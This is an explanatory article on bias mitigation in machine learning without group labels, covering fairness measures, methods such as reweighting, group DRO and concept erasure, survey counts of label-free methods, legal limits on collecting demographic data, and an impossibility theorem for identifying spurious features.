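# Unsupervised bias mitigation in machine learning: methods that work without group labels

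## What bias mitigation is and how it uses group labels

Bias mitigation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that fail far more often on some kinds of input than on others, even when they are accurate overall. Engineers try to fix this by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's outputs. Most of their methods need each training example to have a group label, which identifies the group or condition the example belongs to. Unsupervised bias mitigation reduces bias without using group labels in training. The examples normally still have task labels, which give the answer the model should learn to predict, such as "waterbird" or "angry".

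The word "bias" has several meanings. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a systematic error that affects a model's performance differently for different groups. The paper distinguishes bias from unfairness, which depends on what a society finds appropriate. For example, a college admissions algorithm that uses applicants' demographics to admit more people from underrepresented races is biased in the technical sense but may still be fair. Measuring a gap between groups therefore doesn't settle whether the gap is wrong. People make much of that moral judgement when they choose which measure to use.

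### Two research traditions and one kind of group

Research on fairness between people starts from decisions about loans, jobs or criminal justice, and from a protected attribute, a personal trait such as race or sex that law or policy covers. Research on robustness starts from spurious correlations, links between some property of the input and the task label that hold in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. A metal token is not a protected attribute, but the problem has the same structure. Both fields have a bias attribute, a property that the model should not rely on or perform unequally across, and use it to sort examples into groups.

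In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, an image dataset that became a standard example. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each a waterbird or landbird by species, and pasted it onto a picture of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The task label is the type of bird and the bias attribute is the background, so there are four groups, one for each combination of bird and background.

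| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% |

Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, list the 56 images as waterbirds on land. Some later papers, including Kirichenko and colleagues', swap land and water in these counts for both the birds and the backgrounds, so they list the 56 as landbirds on water.

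Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples. The smallest group has little effect on that average. A model that gets all 56 waterbirds on land wrong and everything else right has a training accuracy of 98.8%. A model that ignores the bird and predicts the label from the background alone gets 240 images wrong and still scores 95%. These 240 images are the bias-conflicting examples, on which the spurious correlation gives the wrong answer.

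Large networks can do better than this on the training set because they can memorise the exceptions, but memorising doesn't help them much on new images. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it fitted the training data perfectly, its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

The same team also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task is to predict whether the person is blond. The bias attribute is sex, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Researchers can treat this as a problem of spurious correlation or of discrimination by sex, and the calculations are the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) links the two formally. When a demographic attribute alone defines the groups,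 maximising performance on the worst group is the same objective as what fairness researchers call minimax fairness.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Write $Y$ for the task label, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction and $A$ for the bias attribute, each taking the value 0 or 1. Demographic parity requires the model to give the positive answer equally often in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

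Wan and colleagues illustrate this criterion with Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In their example, the model predicts a high income for 40% of women and 70% of men, so it does not meet the criterion.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity on two grounds, following earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Second, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity if the true outcome is more common in one group than the other. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 85% of the pictures with water backgrounds contain a waterbird, against 1.6% of those with land backgrounds, so a model that classified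 every bird correctly would violate demographic parity by more than 80 percentage points.

Their alternative is equalized odds, which makes the comparison separately within each true outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$ this requires equal true positive rates across groups, and for $y=0$ equal false positive rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies both. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the condition for $y=1$. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one in every group. In the Adult example, the true positive rate is 50% for women and 86% for men, so the model also fails equal opportunity.

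Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure in robustness research. With $g$ running over the groups,

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \, P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=g)$$

On Waterbirds, equalized odds and worst-group accuracy are both calculated from the same four numbers, which are the model's accuracies on waterbirds and landbirds over land and over water. Equalized odds requires the accuracy for each type of bird to be the same over both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. A model that labels every image a landbird satisfies equalized odds exactly but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

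All these measures use only the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group, so they cannot distinguish between cases where those statistics are identical. Hardt and colleagues construct two such cases. In one, the best-predicting score uses race or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, while in the other it uses only something like income, which directly determines repayment. Most people would judge the two scores differently. They therefore recommend their measure for finding possible problems, not for proving that a score is fair.

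### Why deleting the attribute doesn't work

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the obvious remedy of removing a protected attribute such as race or sex from the data, because other features usually predict the removed attribute. These features are called redundant encodings.

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives a small artificial example. A coin flip sets the protected attribute $r$ to 0 or 1. A hidden quantity is on average one unit higher when $r=1$, and $u$ and $w$ are two separate noisy measurements of it. The task is to predict whether $w$ is above zero, given $r$ and $u$. Ordinary logistic regression learns roughly $\sigma(0.7u + 0.7r)$, where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, so it uses the protected attribute heavily. Deleting $r$ leaves a model that relies on $u$, which is higher on average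 when $r=1$, so the gap between the groups remains.

When the researchers instead trained for demographic parity, the resulting model was roughly $\sigma(0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6)$. Its predictions have the same distribution in both groups because $u - r$ does. In this example, the model needed the attribute to make its predictions independent of it. Deleting the attribute is hardly possible with image datasets such as Waterbirds, where the background is part of the pixels and not a separate column.

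### The supervised techniques

The oldest approach changes how much each example counts. Kamiran and Calders, in a 2012 paper on preprocessing, gave each combination of group and task label a weight equal to its expected frequency divided by its observed frequency, where "expected" means what the frequency would be if group and label were independent:

$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

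If bird type and background were independent in the Waterbirds dataset, about 825 waterbirds would be on land. The dataset has 56, so each of them gets a weight of 14.7, while each landbird on land gets 0.78. After weighting, the background carries no statistical information about the bird type. Resampling has the same effect by drawing examples more or less often.

A more aggressive version gives every group equal influence. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) did this by discarding data until every group was the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this left only 224 of 4,795 images, yet worst-group accuracy averaged 89.1%, against 85.5% for ordinary training on all the images. The network had, however, already been trained on a large general image collection. Sampling the groups equally does not always help. In MultiNLI,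 the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are spuriously linked to contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues found that equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 66.4% to 64.8%.

Penalties and constraints change what training optimises and leave the data unchanged. A penalty adds a second term to the loss, $L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $R$ measures dependence between predictions and the bias attribute, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to fairness relative to accuracy. The survey by Wan and colleagues lists covariance and correlation among the choices for $R$. Computing any of these measures requires the group labels of the training examples.

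A constraint sets the permitted gap between groups in advance. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal and colleagues turned the constrained problem into a sequence of ordinary classification problems in which each example has its own penalty for a mistake. The surrounding procedure uses the group labels to set these penalties, so the underlying learner does not need the protected attribute. The method produces a randomised classifier with the lowest training error that the constraints allow. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, users of the grid-search version supply a difference bound, and the gap between two groups will be at most twice that bound.

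Adversarial training replaces the fixed penalty with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the bias attribute while the main model learns to defeat it. Many versions give the adversary the model's internal representation. The one by Zhang and colleagues gives it the model's output, and what else it gets depends on the goal. For demographic parity the adversary sees the output alone. For equalized odds it also sees the true task label, so that it profits only from whatever the output reveals about the group beyond what the label already reveals. The main model's weights $W$ then follow the gradient

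$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

where $L_P$ is the model's loss on the task and $L_A$ the adversary's loss. The middle term removes the part of each step that would help the adversary, and the last term pushes actively against it with strength $\alpha$.

On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, this changed the false positive rate from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The false negative rate went from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The error rates are now nearly equal, but in good part because the model misses more high-earning men. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is hard to get right, since poor settings make training diverge quickly.

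Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, goes directly after the worst group. It replaces the average loss with the largest of the groups' losses:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{P}_g} [\ell(\theta; (x,y))]$$

Here $\hat{P}_g$ is the training data of group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight, and the weights sum to one. For each example, it increases the weight of the example's group according to the loss, then updates the model with a step scaled by that weight. Groups on which the model does badly therefore have more influence on training.

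Group DRO can fail to improve on ordinary training in large networks, because once a network fits the training set perfectly, every group's loss is close to zero and reducing the largest one changes little. On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, which stops it from memorising, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. In the team's fully tuned comparison on Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

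Last-layer retraining rests on a different diagnosis. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any bias-conflicting examples. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final decision.

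The remedy is to keep the trained network, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This amounts to logistic regression and takes minutes. It raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. It can work only if the useful features reach the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes drop key attributes before that layer, and they report significant gains from retraining on features from all layers.

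Those baselines for ordinary training on Waterbirds, 63.7%, 74.9% and 85.5%, come from three teams using the same type of network. They differ by nearly as much as the methods improve on them, so a method's score is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same paper.

Group-specific thresholds require no retraining. Many systems produce a score and then apply a threshold, and Hardt and colleagues choose thresholds separately for each group so that the chosen fairness measure holds. Equal opportunity needs one threshold per group, while equalized odds generally needs two, with a random draw deciding the cases in between. They tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, for a lender who profits when at least 82% of borrowers at a given score avoid default. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants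 who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Setting the thresholds requires only aggregate statistics on score, outcome and group, but applying them requires knowing every applicant's race.

Linear concept erasure edits the representation, the list of numbers into which a network turns each input. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derived the smallest edit that leaves no linear relationship between these numbers and the bias attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

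$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P \, \Sigma^{+1/2} (x - \mu)$$

with $\mu$ the mean of the representations and $\Sigma$ their covariance. Reading from the right, the formula centres the representation, rescales it so that all directions vary equally, uses the projection $P$ to pick out the direction along which the two groups' averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. It then subtracts the result. Afterwards the two averages coincide, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss in guessing the group than a constant guess would. This property is called linear guardedness.

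Even with this guarantee, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the group, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of the other. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a related method, RLACE, as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the attribute and a restricted linear edit chosen to prevent this. Another related method, SPLINCE, preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. This matters on data like Waterbirds, where a direction that separates water from land also partly separates waterbirds from landbirds.

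### Four points at which a method can use group labels

A method that "needs group labels" may need them in training, in tuning (choosing settings and deciding when to stop), in testing, or in prediction, when the finished model is applied to a new case. The techniques differ most in whether they need labels for training and prediction.

| Technique | Group labels in training | Group label in prediction |
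|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and resampling | On every example | No |
| Penalties and constraints | On every example | Not required |
| Adversarial training | On every example the adversary learns from | Optional, as an input |
| Group DRO | On every example | No |
| Last-layer retraining | Only on the small balanced set | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | Only to set the thresholds | Yes |
| Linear concept erasure | On the data used to fit the edit | No, except in an "oracle" version |

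The oracle version of *LEACE* makes an even smaller edit by using each example's true group label, so it also needs that label for every new example.

Testing any of these methods requires knowing or estimating which group each example belongs to, because all three measures above compare groups. A model trained without group labels may be fair, but showing this requires labels for at least some of the test data. These labels can also be missing because the law restricts collecting them, they cost too much to collect, or nobody knows the bias exists.

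Tuning is the use of group labels that is easiest to overlook. Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings: the bias attribute is known in both the training data and the validation data (the held-out examples used for tuning), only in the validation data, or in neither. Papers often describe methods in the second setting as working without group labels. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong, which requires no group labels, but its designers chose its settings using group-labelled validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in the spurious-correlation literature are tuned this way, and they suggest that anyone who has such labels would do better to train on them.

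Idrissi and colleagues tuned seven methods on four datasets, first with group labels in the validation data and then by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. Without the labels, average worst-group accuracy dropped by 10.4 to 24.4 points depending on the method, and by 15.6 points for ordinary training. Tuning is also easier on Waterbirds than it would be on most real data, because Sagawa and colleagues built its validation set to show each type of bird equally often over land and water. They caution that if the validation set were as skewed as the training set, choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier.

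## Why most methods need group labels and why the labels are missing

Most methods need group labels because most definitions of fairness compare groups. Wan and colleagues list 11 measures of fairness and mark ten as requiring a known protected attribute. The exception is minimax fairness, which they call Rawlsian max-min fairness and which depends only on the worst-off group. A method can pursue it without labels by treating the examples the model handles worst as the disadvantaged group. But Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024) point out in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* that these examples may be noisy outliers rather than members of any disadvantaged group.

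Researchers disagree on whether individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly, needs group labels. Wan and colleagues count it among the measures that do, while Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, say it doesn't. It does need a measure of how similar two people are, which often takes expert knowledge to define.

The available software and data also favour methods that use labels. According to *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025), every mitigation algorithm in three popular toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-if Tool, requires the true protected attribute. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) found 324 publications with experiments, of which 77% used the Adult census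 data and 51% used COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. Both datasets record race and sex, so researchers who use them have the labels they need, which probably explains part of the imbalance.

### How many methods do without group labels

The claim that unsupervised methods are scarce often goes back to the survey by Wan and colleagues. Its table of penalty and constraint methods has 22 entries. The attribute is known in 18 and unknown in three, and the last entry concerns matching papers to reviewers, where protected attributes don't come up. The three methods for unknown attributes are:

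- distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which gives more weight to examples with a high loss
- adversarially reweighted learning, in which a second network chooses the weights so as to make the first network's task harder
- proxy fairness, which applies an ordinary label-based method to groups defined by a correlated feature, such as zip code in place of race

The survey also describes one study of disentangled representations, in which each number is meant to capture a separate property of the input. That makes four studies, and Wan and colleagues call research in this direction "relatively lacking". They searched for "fair machine learning" and related words and kept only the most representative papers of each type, so the survey was not meant to be a complete count.

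Mowery (2022) relied on this survey in *Neural Contrastive Clustering*, which introduces a new unsupervised method for text. Mowery writes that the survey found three unsupervised studies, but cites four papers for them. The group DRO paper by Sagawa and colleagues doesn't belong among them, because its method needs a group label on every training example. The error began with Wan and colleagues, who cite the same paper as an example of research on missing attributes. The other three papers cover DRO, adversarial reweighting and disentanglement. Mowery mentions proxy fairness elsewhere, as a way of adapting supervised techniques.

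The mistake is easy to make because DRO and group DRO have similar names and Tatsunori Hashimoto is an author of both papers. Both methods minimise a worst-case loss, but DRO considers every distribution within a set distance of the training data, while group DRO considers only the labelled groups. Wang and colleagues repeat the error three years after Mowery, listing group DRO among the methods for completely missing demographics, but Kenfack and colleagues classify it correctly.

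Hort and colleagues ran a much larger search and collected 341 publications, but they do not count how many need group labels. They sort the publications by the stage at which a method acts: 123 change the training data, 212 the training procedure and 56 the finished model or its outputs, with some publications in more than one category. Some methods that work without labels are therefore mixed in with those that need them. The collection includes at least eight of the 26 methods that Kenfack and colleagues tabulate, though three of the eight use some group labels. This overlap gives only a minimum number of methods that work without labels and is little help in estimating their true share.

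Kenfack and colleagues cover missing, noisy and private attributes, and two of their tables list 13 methods each. In the table on proxies, eight methods use a limited supply of group labels, sometimes from another dataset, and five use none. The other table covers methods that try to improve results for the worst-performing group without knowing which group it is. One of these, the data balancing of Idrissi and colleagues, needs group labels only in some versions. If it is included, the two tables list 18 methods that can train without group labels.

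The table by Wang and colleagues lists 31 methods and marks demographics as completely missing for 20, partially missing for ten and not applicable for one. Two of the 20, group DRO and SLSD, don't belong there. SLSD learns about groups from a second dataset that has demographic labels. That leaves 18 methods, the same number as from Kenfack and colleagues, but only nine are in both sets. Together, the two surveys list about 27 different methods that can train without group labels.

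| Survey | Scope | Entries | Count by label requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Penalties and constraints, representative papers only | 22 | 18 known, 3 unknown, 1 not applicable |
| Hort and colleagues | Classification of tabular data | 341 | None given |
| Kenfack and colleagues | Proxies and unknown worst groups | 26 | 8 use some group labels, up to 18 use none |
| Wang and colleagues | Incomplete demographics | 31 | 20 completely missing (18 after correction), 10 partially, 1 not applicable |

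These totals show that "three unsupervised studies" is the count from one selective survey, not from the whole literature. The totals can't be used to measure how fast the field grew, because each survey had its own rules for what to include.

### Why the count depends on the field

Mowery studied what the paper calls correlation bias. A model that classifies emotions in social media posts learns to associate words such as "hydroxychloroquine" and "mandate" with anger, because people often used them in angry posts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mowery notes that none of the three studies was designed for this kind of spurious correlation.

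But researchers on spurious correlations had already published several methods that work without group labels. Learning from Failure (2020) trains one network to be as biased as possible, then trains a second network with more weight on the examples the first gets wrong. GEORGE (2020) clusters a trained network's features and uses the clusters as groups. Just Train Twice and EIIL (both 2021) use a first model to find the worst group's examples. Mowery cites none of the four. The claim that such methods were scarce was reasonable for fairness research, but it did not account for research on spurious correlations, which studied the problem most directly.

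Surveys' search rules keep the two fields apart. Hort and colleagues included only publications that describe human biases and use tabular data, which ruled out methods tested only on images or text. A method tested only on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images, meets neither condition. Kenfack and colleagues found more methods partly because they searched both fields. Six of the 13 methods in their table on unknown worst groups were tested on Waterbirds or on images of handwritten digits whose colour is spuriously linked to the digit.

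Fairness researchers usually know the attribute in advance and have a column for it in their standard datasets, while someone training an image classifier may not know what the bias is. Methods can aim for high worst-group accuracy without group labels, which they can't do for most fairness measures.

Researchers who study spurious correlations disagree about how much progress they have made in working without group labels. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) says there have been many efforts to avoid group annotations. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, says existing methods still need some group labels to formulate their learning objectives, and lists mitigation without group labels as a direction for future research.

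Both are partly right, because they use different criteria for whether a method needs group labels. Just Train Twice uses group labels for tuning but not in its learning objective, so the survey's statement is too broad. The 2023 paper on automatic feature reweighting also uses them for tuning, and states that they are auxiliary information about the spurious features. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) similarly criticizes SSA, ZIN and DISC for needing extra information, such as human inspection or a few annotations.

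Comparisons of bias mitigation methods sometimes leave out label-free ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests several correction methods, and all except CFKD require group labels.

### What practitioners say about missing labels

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed another 267. Many teams could collect demographic information only at a coarse level, if at all. For instance, a team might know the demographic make-up of a school but not the race or sex of each pupil using its software.

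Teams also had trouble working out which groups to check. According to Hort and colleagues, interviewees most often responded to bias by collecting more training data. One wondered whether it was fair to single out particular groups for this.

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people working on algorithmic fairness or in related jobs. Some could use no personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. Participants also raised questions that better access would not settle, such as how to define social categories, what counts as meaningful consent and whether a company should guess someone's demographics. The researchers explicitly decline to recommend simply making demographic data easier to collect.

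Neither study used a random sample of the industry, so we can't estimate from them what share of companies lack labels. They are better evidence of why labels are missing. The reasons are that the law or the cost prevents collection, people decline to answer, or nobody knows which attribute to record. A change in the law would affect each of these differently.

### When the law or the cost prevents collection

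Papers on missing labels often mention the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. There are ten exceptions, including explicit consent, as well as substantial public interest and research where EU or national law provides for them. The rule is therefore less absolute than Kenfack and colleagues suggest when they say that the GDPR prevents the use of racial information about customers.

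Sex and age are not among the special categories of data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. A company that wants to compare its model's errors for men and women still needs a lawful basis, as it does for any personal data, but Article 9 does not prohibit the comparison. Research that uses sex as its example therefore cannot rely on Article 9 when it cites the GDPR as the reason for working without labels.

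Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act added an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process these special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period.

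The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which extended the permission to companies that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where the processing was necessary and proportionate. Parliament and the member states changed the proposal before adopting it, so the exact conditions now in force may differ. Whatever the conditions, a company that is allowed to use sensitive data still has to obtain it.

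American credit law generally forbids creditors to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (12 CFR 1002.5, part of Regulation B). Wang and colleagues say that creditors must ensure fairness without collecting or using this information. But a creditor may ask for it as part of a self-test, a check on its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, if it tells applicants that they don't have to answer.

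For mortgages, by contrast, section 1002.13 requires lenders to ask people who apply for a loan to buy or refinance their main home about their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. A bank can therefore have group labels for its mortgages but none for its car loans, for which lenders and regulators have had to estimate race from other information.

Legislators could remove this legal obstacle, and the mortgage rule shows that they can even replace a ban on collecting group labels with a requirement to collect them. They have much less influence over cost, which is the usual obstacle for images and text. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls group annotation costly and hard to achieve, and the 2024 paper on group inference adds that it is labour-intensive and subject to human bias. For example, it is legal to label whether a bird is in front of water, but someone has to look at every picture.

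Labels are even harder to collect when the relevant cases are rare. For Mowery's study, an annotator read 20,043 sentences and marked those that a biased reader could easily mistake for anger. The annotator found 263, or about one in every 76 sentences. Mowery thinks the true proportion is higher, because the annotator marked only fairly obvious cases.

### When people decline to answer

Some organisations are free to ask people for their group labels but don't get an answer. Kenfack and colleagues give the example of a credit card company that makes demographic questions optional and so has labels for only a few customers. Wang and colleagues note that people applying for jobs in a field dominated by the other sex may hide their sex for fear of discrimination. If so, the people most worried about bias are the least likely to appear in the data used to measure it. Self-reported answers can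 also be wrong.

Platforms differ in what they ask users. A 2020 comparison, cited in the 2025 paper on inferred attributes, found that Facebook required a gender and birthdate to open an account, while LinkedIn required neither. A researcher who combines data from several platforms will have gaps even if every user answers every question.

One proposed solution is for a trusted third party to hold the demographic data and test the company's model. Wang and colleagues point out that this still needs a high response rate when participation is voluntary, and that some people would not trust the third party either. Using a third party also adds legal and administrative costs, and means one more organisation could leak the data.

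If a mortgage applicant declines to give their ethnicity, race and sex, section 1002.13 requires the lender to record them as far as possible from the applicant's appearance or surname. The resulting label is the lender's guess instead of the applicant's own answer. A legislature could make answers compulsory, but that would override the privacy that people were trying to protect by refusing.

Labels from only some people are still useful. Eight methods in Kenfack and colleagues' table use limited demographic data, so they can learn from the people who did respond. Some train a model to predict the missing labels. Another, APOD, selects the people whose labels would help most and obtains those labels from a human annotator.

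### When nobody knows which attribute matters

Mowery argues that labels can also be missing because a crisis such as the pandemic creates sources of bias that developers can't predict, and labelling new data for each one takes too long. Before 2020, for example, developers had little reason to label sentences that mentioned hydroxychloroquine.

The obvious protected attribute can also be the wrong one to use. Wang and colleagues describe Gender Shades, an audit of facial analysis software, which grouped people by skin type rather than race because racial categories vary across times and places, and people in the same category can look very different. For software that detects toxic comments, they suggest dialect may matter more than a legally protected trait. Age may be of little use in an education dataset if most students are about the same age.

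Even a known image attribute may not divide neatly into groups. The 2026 reproducibility study assigned labels for background colour and object size arbitrarily because these attributes have no natural dividing line, unlike a watermark, which is either present or absent. *The Clever Hans Mirage* warns that human labelling can also miss low-level patterns that people cannot perceive.

Changing the law would not help here, because even a company with full permission to collect sensitive data can't ask about an attribute that nobody has thought of. Fewer of the unsupervised methods apply, too. Proxy fairness needs no group labels, but whoever chooses zip code as a stand-in has already decided that race is the concern. FairRF, another method in both recent surveys, likewise requires the user to name features related to the missing attribute. Methods based on high errors or clusters don't need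 this information, but they rely on the assumption that the groups they find are related to the bias.

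## What theory says can be learned without group labels

Several theorems show that a method with only inputs and task labels must make assumptions about the bias. A group label gives the value of an attribute for each example and identifies that attribute as the one the model shouldn't rely on. Someone training an image classifier often doesn't know which attribute that is, while someone checking a lender's decisions often knows the attribute but not its value for each applicant. There are impossibility results for both problems.

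### Two explanations for the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a label $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to 0 or 1. $X_1$ agrees with the label in 75% of examples and $X_2$ in 85%. Both agree with it in 63.75%, only $X_1$ in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

Half the data come from each of two environments, such as two hospitals or two years. In the first explanation, $X_1$ is the true signal. The label copies $X_1$ 75% of the time in both environments, and $X_2$ copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second explanation, $X_2$ is the true signal. The label copies $X_2$ 85% of the time in both environments, and $X_1$ copies the label 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

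| True signal | Feature | Agreement in environment 1 | Agreement in environment 2 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| $X_2$ | $X_1$ | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| $X_2$ | $X_2$ | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Knowing which environment each example came from is enough to tell the two explanations apart, because only the true signal agrees with the label equally often in both environments. Once the data are mixed, the explanations give identical distributions. For example, under either explanation, the probability that both features agree with the label is $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$.

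The choice between them has a large effect on worst-group accuracy. A model that predicts the label from $X_1$ alone scores 75% in every group if $X_1$ is the true signal. If $X_1$ is spurious, the model scores 0% on the examples where $X_1$ disagrees with the label. A model that uses only $X_2$ scores 85% in every group if $X_2$ is the true signal and 0% on the worst group if it isn't. No rule based on these two features, even one that combines them, can guarantee a higher worst-group accuracy under both explanations than the 50% guaranteed by a coin flip.

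### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is not peculiar to the example. They define the true signal, or invariant features $X_v$, as the direct causes of the label, because the probability of the label given its causes stays the same under any intervention on other variables. The remaining features, $X_s$, are spurious. Their Theorem 1 says that for any mixed distribution $P(X,Y)$ in which the spurious features and the label have non-zero probability, there is another process with invariant features $X'_v$ and spurious features $X'_s$ such that

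$$X'_v \neq X_v, \qquad X'_v \cap X_s \neq \emptyset, \qquad P(X',Y') = P(X,Y)$$

Some other process generates exactly the same data, but in that process at least one of the spurious features causes the label.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. The rules of probability allow any joint distribution to be factored in any order, including

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

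Read from left to right, this describes how to generate the data in three steps: draw the spurious features, use them to draw the label, and then draw the features that used to be the causes. The proof turns the second step into a causal mechanism by setting $Y' = F^{-1}_{Y \mid X_s}(\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the label given the spurious features. The third step works the same way. If there are several true causes, the proof replaces only one of them.

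The theorem assumes that the exact distribution is already known, so collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help.

### A test on coloured digits

Lin and colleagues also tested both explanations on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In CMNIST, a standard dataset, shape is the true signal and colour is spurious. They built a second dataset, MCOLOR, that reverses these roles. The agreement rates match the example above, except that the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of test images.

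They compared ordinary training with EIIL and Learning from Failure, two methods that use no environment labels and each rely on a biased first model. They also tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses environment labels to search for features that allow the same classifier to be optimal in every environment.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, CMNIST (shape is true) | Test accuracy, MCOLOR (colour is true) |
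|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the true signal only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

In both datasets, ordinary training relies mainly on colour because it is the stronger feature, while EIIL relies on shape. EIIL averages 42.5% over the two datasets and ordinary training averages 47.3%, so EIIL's success on CMNIST depends on its assumption holding for that dataset.

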